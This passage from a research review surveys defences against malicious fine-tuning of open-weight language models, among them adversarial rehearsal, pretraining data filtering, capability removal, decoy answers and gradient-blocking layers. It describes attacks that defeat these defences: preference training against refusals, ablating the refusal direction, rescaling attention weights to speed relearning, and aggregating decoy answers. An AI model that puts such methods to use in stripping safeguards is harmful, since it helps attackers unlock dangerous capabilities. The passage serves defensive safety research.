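1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on harmful answers for 300 steps. The attack vector δ is the copy's weights minus the original's.
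2. Train the original model for 1,000 steps to minimise αL_align(θ + δ) + (1 − α)L_align(θ), where α is a weight between 0 and 1.
3. Throw the copy away and repeat, 15 times in all.

The first term in step 2 trains the model to refuse even when its weights have moved by δ. The second term keeps it refusing when its weights are unchanged. The whole process took just over twice as long as ordinary safety training.

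The theory behind PATCHER favours longer rehearsals, but only for a real attack that resembles the rehearsed one. If the rehearsal has T_train steps and the real attack T_test, the relative error in the gradient that PATCHER trains on is at most about

η[M₁T_test + M₂G(T_test − T_train)]

Here η is the step size, M₁ and M₂ limit how quickly the gradients of the harmful and alignment losses can change, and G limits the size of the harmful gradient relative to the alignment gradient. If the rehearsal is as long as the real attack, the second term disappears, but the first still grows with the attack's length. The result also assumes that the attacker uses the developer's harmful data and step size.

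PATCHER's default test already includes benign data. The attacker trained all the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on one harmful example for every four school mathematics problems. A large model, Qwen3-Max, then rated each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. On AdvBench, a standard set of harmful instructions, the success rate was 56.0% after ordinary safety training and 18.2% with PATCHER.

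The harmful examples in that test came from BeaverTails, the dataset also used for the rehearsals. With examples from Toxic-DPO instead, PATCHER lost most of its effect, lowering the success rate only from 76.1% to 71.4%. It also protected a larger model less well. With the default mixture, it reduced an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's compliance with AdvBench requests from 90.7% to 56.4%.

The appendix reports attacks by someone who knows about PATCHER. The figures below are average success rates over three sets of harmful requests (AdvBench, BeaverTails and HEx-PHI).

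| Attack | Ordinary safety training | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|
| Default, with mathematics as the benign data | 51.1% | 20.9% |
| Programming instructions as the benign data | 48.7% | 36.2% |
| General instructions (Alpaca) as the benign data | 48.8% | 42.8% |
| All benign data first, then harmful | 44.5% | 30.8% |
| All harmful data first, then benign | 30.2% | 21.9% |
| Short training against the model's own refusals, then default | 21.3% | 28.1% |
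| Longer training against the model's own refusals, then default | 36.5% | 29.9% |
| Training to prefer harmful answers to refusals, then default (two versions) | 46.8%, 40.7% | 44.6%, 42.1% |
| Default at the most damaging learning rate tried | 79.9% | 64.4% |

Changing the order of the data did not defeat PATCHER, but the defence did no better than ordinary safety training when the attacker changed the loss, first training the model to prefer harmful answers to its own refusals. The PATCHER team found that this attack made refusals much less likely, which the rehearsed attacks had not prepared the model for.

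The choice of benign data matters most for an attacker who wants a useful model. Replacing mathematics with Alpaca's general instructions doubled the attack's success rate against PATCHER, but slightly lowered it against a model with ordinary safety training. The two changes differ by about 24 percentage points, so general instructions seem to weaken PATCHER in particular, beyond any loosening of refusals they cause in all models. They also suit the attacker's aim of keeping the model useful. After the Alpaca attack, the PATCHER model scored 41.9% on MMLU and the model with ordinary safety training scored 35.7%. However, the test compares two kinds of benign data, so it doesn't show the effect of adding benign data, and the appendix doesn't report how much the results vary across seeds.

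The size of PATCHER's lead also depends heavily on the judge. When the team rescored the default attack with four other large models, the attack's average success rate was between 13.5% and 21.6% against ordinary safety training and between 10.2% and 16.9% against PATCHER. PATCHER still led with every judge, but by 3 to 6 percentage points instead of 30. A student who labelled a sample of answers by hand agreed with 74% to 81% of Qwen3-Max's success verdicts, depending on the benchmark.

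### Never teaching the capability

An attacker can't unlock knowledge that a model never had. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of the pretraining data and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on the rest. The filtering used less than 1% of the total training computation and caused no observed loss of unrelated abilities.

The filtered models resisted fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The fine-tuning text was expert-labelled papers on biological risk, according to EleutherAI's blog post *Deep Ignorance*. This attack was much larger than those in the earlier experiments. Even at 300 tokens each, the 27,000 harmful examples in Zloczower and colleagues' October attack would total only about 8 million tokens.

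A benign-retention term could help this attacker keep the model useful, since long training on one narrow subject tends to erode a model's other abilities. The attacker would still need as much harmful data as before, because the term can't supply the missing biology.

Filtering pretraining data can't protect a model that already exists. It suits harms that depend on specialist knowledge, but writing a threatening letter or a fraudulent advertisement takes only ordinary language skills, which no developer would filter out. An attacker might also supply the missing knowledge by putting the relevant papers in the prompt.

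Filters also remove harmless text. EleutherAI reports that its models kept most of their performance despite losing a significant amount of benign data. More precise filters may reduce this loss. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. This reduced medical ability as much as document filtering did but harmed other abilities less.

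Knowledge filtered out of the training data may also be recoverable from related data. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, a post from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), discusses models such as Evo 2 that learn from DNA and protein sequences. Their developers leave out dangerous pathogens, but fine-tuning or probing the hidden layers can recover harmful knowledge. These models are trained only on biological data, so the remaining sequences may have a lot in common with the missing ones. A language model that lacks one specialist subject may resist such recovery better, but that would need testing.

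### Removing the capability after training

A developer with a finished model could try to delete the capability instead. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, set two conditions for success:

loss of other abilities ≤ ε

max over attacks a and question formats f of M_f(a(θ)) ≤ τ

Here θ is the edited weights, a(θ) is the weights after an attack within the allowed budget, and M_f is the model's performance on the deleted capability when tested with questions in format f. The limits ε and τ are set in advance. None of the tested methods met both conditions. The tests used harmless stand-ins, such as geography facts and the programming language Perl, in models of up to 8 billion parameters.

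A refusal, or even a failure to answer, is poor evidence that a model has forgotten something. Researchers trained Qwen3-8B to refuse a set of geography questions, and it refused all 159 test questions. They then had a weaker model suggest possible answers and asked Qwen3-8B to say yes or no to each. When the right answer was among the suggestions, Qwen3-8B picked it 90.8% of the time, compared with 96.2% before the defence. The method was no use as an attack, because the weaker model's most frequent suggestion was right just as often as Qwen3-8B's pick over the whole set.

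Deeper edits were hard to control. When Proud and Fram edited all 36 layers to remove Perl, the share of programming problems the model solved declined slowly, then fell from 45.5% to 11.4% within six training steps. They tried to stop such edits at the right moment in five new runs, but in three the model lost too much skill in Bash, another programming language, before it had lost enough in Perl. Adding Bash to the data the edit was meant to preserve didn't help in five further runs.

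Editing a single layer did less damage to other skills. All five single-layer runs had a point at which Perl was sufficiently impaired and the measured neighbouring skills were intact. But fine-tuning on eight examples then restored at least half of the lost Perl performance in every run. Such a small attack is unlikely to damage the rest of the model much, so the attacker would hardly need a benign-retention term.

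Proud and Fram also found that resistance to one attack did not carry over to another. They trained three models to keep refusing while a simulated edit removed the internal direction associated with refusal. After a real edit of this kind, they still refused 89% to nearly 100% of the time, whereas models with plain refusal training refused 0%. Fine-tuning broke both groups within eight steps.

Developers often train in 32-bit precision and release the weights in 16-bit, which rounds off very small changes. The gentlest relearning attack lost 82% of the Perl performance it had recovered when the model was tested in 16-bit precision. Stronger attacks lost almost nothing, so rounding is not a defence, but someone who tests only gentle attacks in 16-bit precision could mistake it for one.

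Four methods for locating a capability before deleting it brought no clear improvement. Proud and Fram conclude that removal after training "cannot carry an open-weight safety case on its own today". Their evidence covers existing methods and modest models, so it does not rule out a better method.

### Why removing information gives no guarantee

Suppose a better method removed every trace of the harmful information. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues prove that even this would not, by itself, guarantee that an attacker needs many steps to restore the capability. They measure information as mutual information, as in the argument for RepNoise. A guarantee would be a rule B that turns the information I in a released model into a minimum number of training steps:

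B(I) ≤ steps that the fastest allowed attack needs

The rule has to hold for every model with that value of I. The argument against it goes as follows.

**Different weights can compute the same function.** In the earlier model, which multiplies its input by the product of two weights, a and b, the pairs (0.4, 0.4) and (4, 0.04) both give 0.16. The two versions therefore produce identical outputs and contain the same information about the harmful task.

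**Those weights can learn at different speeds.** If the harmful task is again to return the input unchanged, a small gradient step of size η changes ab by about

η(1 − ab)(a² + b²)

The sum a² + b² is 0.32 for the first pair and about 16 for the second, so the second model learns the harmful task about 50 times as fast at the start. The same trick works on language models, because some weights in their attention layers affect the output only through their product. An attacker can rescale these weights in a single pass, without any data or training.

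Both models have the same I, so the rule gives them the same guaranteed minimum number of steps. That minimum can't be higher than the number of steps the faster model needs.

**The fastest version may need one step.** If the model multiplies its input, either 1 or −1, by a single weight a, and a is released at 0, the output is always 0 and contains no information about the right answer. The harmful loss is ½(a − 1)² and its gradient at 0 is −1, so one step of size 1 moves a to 1 and brings the loss to 0. B(0) can therefore be at most 1, which is useless as a guarantee.

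The example also applies to data filtering, because a developer who never used the harmful data could release this same model. If separate weights handle the benign task, the attack doesn't change them, so the model becomes fully harmful and stays fully useful even without a benign-retention term in the attacker's training loss.

The proof rules out a guarantee based on information alone, but Rosati, Carbo and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show filtering or deletion to be useless. In the one-step example, the model's input already contains the answer, and training only has to switch on a connection. A language model that was never trained on text about a dangerous technique has to get the facts from somewhere, and the theorem doesn't cover how long that takes in practice.

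The team also retested the *Deep Ignorance* models, fine-tuning the filtered and unfiltered versions on about 1,170 of WMDP's biosecurity questions and testing them on 100 others. The unfiltered model answered 60.0% correctly and the filtered one 45.3%. Rescaling the filtered model's attention weights to speed up learning raised its score to 54.0%, while rescaling the unfiltered model's attention weights to slow learning lowered its score to 42.7%. They describe the resistance found in *Deep Ignorance* as an artefact of how the weights represent the model, which goes further than the evidence.

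The retest shows that a short attack can make the benefit of filtering look larger or smaller than it is. But an attacker who knows how to speed up one model could try to speed up the other, and the team did not test that. Even with rescaling, the filtered model scored six points below the ordinary unfiltered one. With 100 test questions, each score has a standard error of about five points, so that gap and the nine-point gain from rescaling are both uncertain. The attack was also only one pass through a small set of multiple-choice questions, a tiny fraction of the 300 million tokens in the original test. It used no benign data, and the team did not report how it affected the models' other abilities.

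### Giving the attacker false answers

Russinovich (2026), in *Fool's Gold*, accepts that attackers will remove refusals and tries to make the answers they get unreliable. The main attack in the study is an edit that finds the direction in the model's activations associated with refusal and removes it from the weights. The defence simulates this edit during training and minimises

L_decoy(A(θ)) + L_refuse(θ) + λL_drift(θ)

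A(θ) is the weights after the simulated edit. L_decoy is low when the edited model gives a fluent answer in which one critical detail is wrong. The other two terms keep the unedited model refusing harmful requests and keep its benign answers close to the original model's. In a later stage, Russinovich samples answers from the edited model and trains it to prefer the wrong ones to the usable ones.

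An experiment with a harmless marker phrase shows that training can tie a behaviour to the attack. Russinovich trained Qwen3-14B to produce the phrase only when the simulated edit was in place. On new prompts, the phrase appeared in 0.55% of the released model's answers and 99.98% of the attacked model's. When the training left out the simulated edit, the phrase appeared in 78.31% of the released model's answers and 0.14% of the attacked model's.

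Seven of the eight models in the main study met the targets set in advance. After a fresh attack, 51% to 90% of their answers to unseen hazardous requests contained a fatal flaw, as graded by GPT-4.1. That was 27 to 84 percentage points more than for attacked models that had no defence.

An attacker can ask the same question many times and combine the answers. Russinovich tested this by taking 64 answers to each of 24 requests and choosing the most common value for every critical detail. This produced a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of requests with the defended Qwen3-14B and 62.5% with Qwen3.5-27B. The figure for Qwen3-14B rose to 41.7% when the attacker could also check whether a proposed detail was right. So the defence makes some models much less reliable but leaves others fairly easy to exploit.

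The closest test to a mixed objective used reinforcement learning. The attacker rewarded the defended Qwen3-14B for complying and penalised it for drifting from its starting behaviour, which serves much the same purpose as a benign-retention term. Refusals disappeared, but 53% to 63% of the answers to unseen requests still had a fatal flaw, compared with 7% to 8% for undefended models after the same attack. The version of the attack that trained all the weights earned a higher reward on the defended model than on the undefended one. Its judge scored compliance, so the errors in over half of the answers did not lower the reward. A harm score based on compliance would also miss the effect of this defence.

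The fine-tuning tests also covered benign data and unverified hazardous data, but Russinovich excludes an attacker who trains on verified correct answers. Such an attacker already has some of the information the defence is meant to withhold. The exclusion is still a serious gap, because malicious fine-tuning consists of training on the answers the attacker wants. Training on a small set of correct answers might make the model truthful about hazardous subjects in general, since the correct knowledge is still in its weights. A benign-retention term alone does not train the model to do this.

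The defence also fails if the original model is public, because an attacker can use that one. A procedure with a fatal flaw fails as written, but someone who follows it could still hurt people. Russinovich says that safe deployment would need closer control over what the false answers contain.

### Changing the gradients

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Immunity*, try to stop harmful examples from teaching the model anything. They insert a fixed layer after the model's last main layer. If h is the row of activations entering it for one token, its output is

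O(h) = (hWhᵀ)h

where W is a matrix that the developer chooses and nobody trains. Every term in the layer's gradient contains hW or its counterpart hWᵀ. The developer picks a symmetric W that makes hW close to zero for harmful examples, so almost no gradient gets through to the earlier layers. With a single number in place of h, the output would be Wh³ and its derivative 3Wh², which vanishes when W is zero.

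The layer also distorts the model's normal output, so a second component, the inverse adapter, undoes the distortion. It divides the output by hWhᵀ, which is a single number, to get back h. But if hW is exactly zero, both that number and the output are zero, and h cannot be recovered. The working version therefore blocks the gradient when hW falls below a threshold.

When the gate blocks a harmful example, the harmful gradient g_h is zero in the earlier layers and only the benign part, λg_c, remains, so a mixed objective gains little from that example. To succeed, the attacker would need benign data that weakens refusals by itself or moves harmful examples past the threshold. Huang, Zeng and colleagues observed that the gate kept some of its blocking ability after safe fine-tuning. This is encouraging, but safe fine-tuning doesn't test the gate against an attacker looking for such data.

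Across six combinations of model and dataset, the defence kept the success rate of harmful requests close to its level before the attack. On BeaverTails, it improved safety but reduced usefulness more clearly. The threat model is limited to an attacker with about 100 harmful examples and one GPU.

The main difficulty is protecting the gate after release. Huang, Zeng and colleagues assume that the attacker can't delete, bypass or replace it, perhaps because the developer has encrypted it or tied it into other parts of the model. They argue that defeating these protections would take far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. With ordinary open weights, though, the attacker has the whole model. The gate and the inverse adapter together are meant to leave the model's output unchanged, so removing both should leave a working model without the defence. The method looks more promising for a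 fine-tuning service, where the provider controls the gate.

BECON, the plateau defence, leaves all the weights open and tries to make the harmful loss flat. Earlier work relied on an upper bound on this loss, but the loss can fall quickly even when its upper bound falls slowly. Nguyen and colleagues therefore derive lower bounds, which can show that an attack is slow.

These bounds weaken when the attacker takes larger steps. With very small steps, the main term of the bound given earlier shrinks as (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ over t steps, but with larger steps it shrinks as (1 − 1/κ)³ᵗ. If κ is 100, then after 100 steps the main term is about 37% of the starting gap with very small steps and 5% with larger ones.

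The assumptions also limit what a plateau can do. If the harmful loss is bowl-shaped everywhere and its smallest curvature is σ_min, Nguyen and colleagues show that

L_h − L_h* ≤ ‖g_h‖² / (2σ_min)

Suppose the harmful gradient has length 0.1. If σ_min is 0.1, the harmful loss is within 0.05 of its minimum, so the model is already about as harmful as it can be. If σ_min is 0.001, the loss could be as much as 5 above the minimum. A small gradient therefore protects the model only when the bowl is nearly flat in some direction, which is why BECON is also designed to raise the condition number. BECON can't measure the curvature of a large model directly, so it uses the sizes of gradients on parts of a small batch instead. A real language model's loss isn't bowl-shaped, so the benign-data tests reported earlier are better evidence about BECON than the theorem is.

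### Releasing a model without relying on a defence

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) explains how the company decided to release its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. Much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, the company assessed how dangerous the models could become and whether they would add to the risk from models already available.

Thinking Machines tested Inkling for dangerous knowledge and the ability to use it, and the results were similar to those of other open-weight models. Four outside organisations also tested it before release, including FAR.AI, which looked for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A fine-tuning study then tried to bring out the worst the models could do. Thinking Machines concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk. This kind of argument can hold even if an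 attack removes a model's refusals, but, as the company recognises, it works only for models that are no more dangerous than those already public.

Thinking Machines hopes to separate dangerous abilities from general ones in more capable models. It cites *Deep Ignorance* as early evidence but reports no experiment of its own. It warns that a model that reasons well might work out what the developer filtered from its training data, and that there may be no clean line between dangerous and ordinary technical knowledge. The first problem is worse when an attacker keeps the model's general ability intact, because the model would use that ability to work out the missing knowledge.

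Proud and Fram plan to attempt the separation during training by sending what the model learns about a dangerous subject into a dedicated set of weights, which the developer could remove before release. They also suggest tying refusal to the computations that a dangerous task needs, so that removing one damages the other. This second idea is a form of self-destruction defence, and a mixed objective would be an obvious test of it.

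Until such a defence works, Thinking Machines proposes widening access in stages. A company could first offer the model through a monitored service, then let customers fine-tune it there, and publish the weights only if the evidence supports it. Customers at the fine-tuning stage could train with a mixed objective, because they can choose their own data and loss functions, but the provider could still monitor them and withdraw access.
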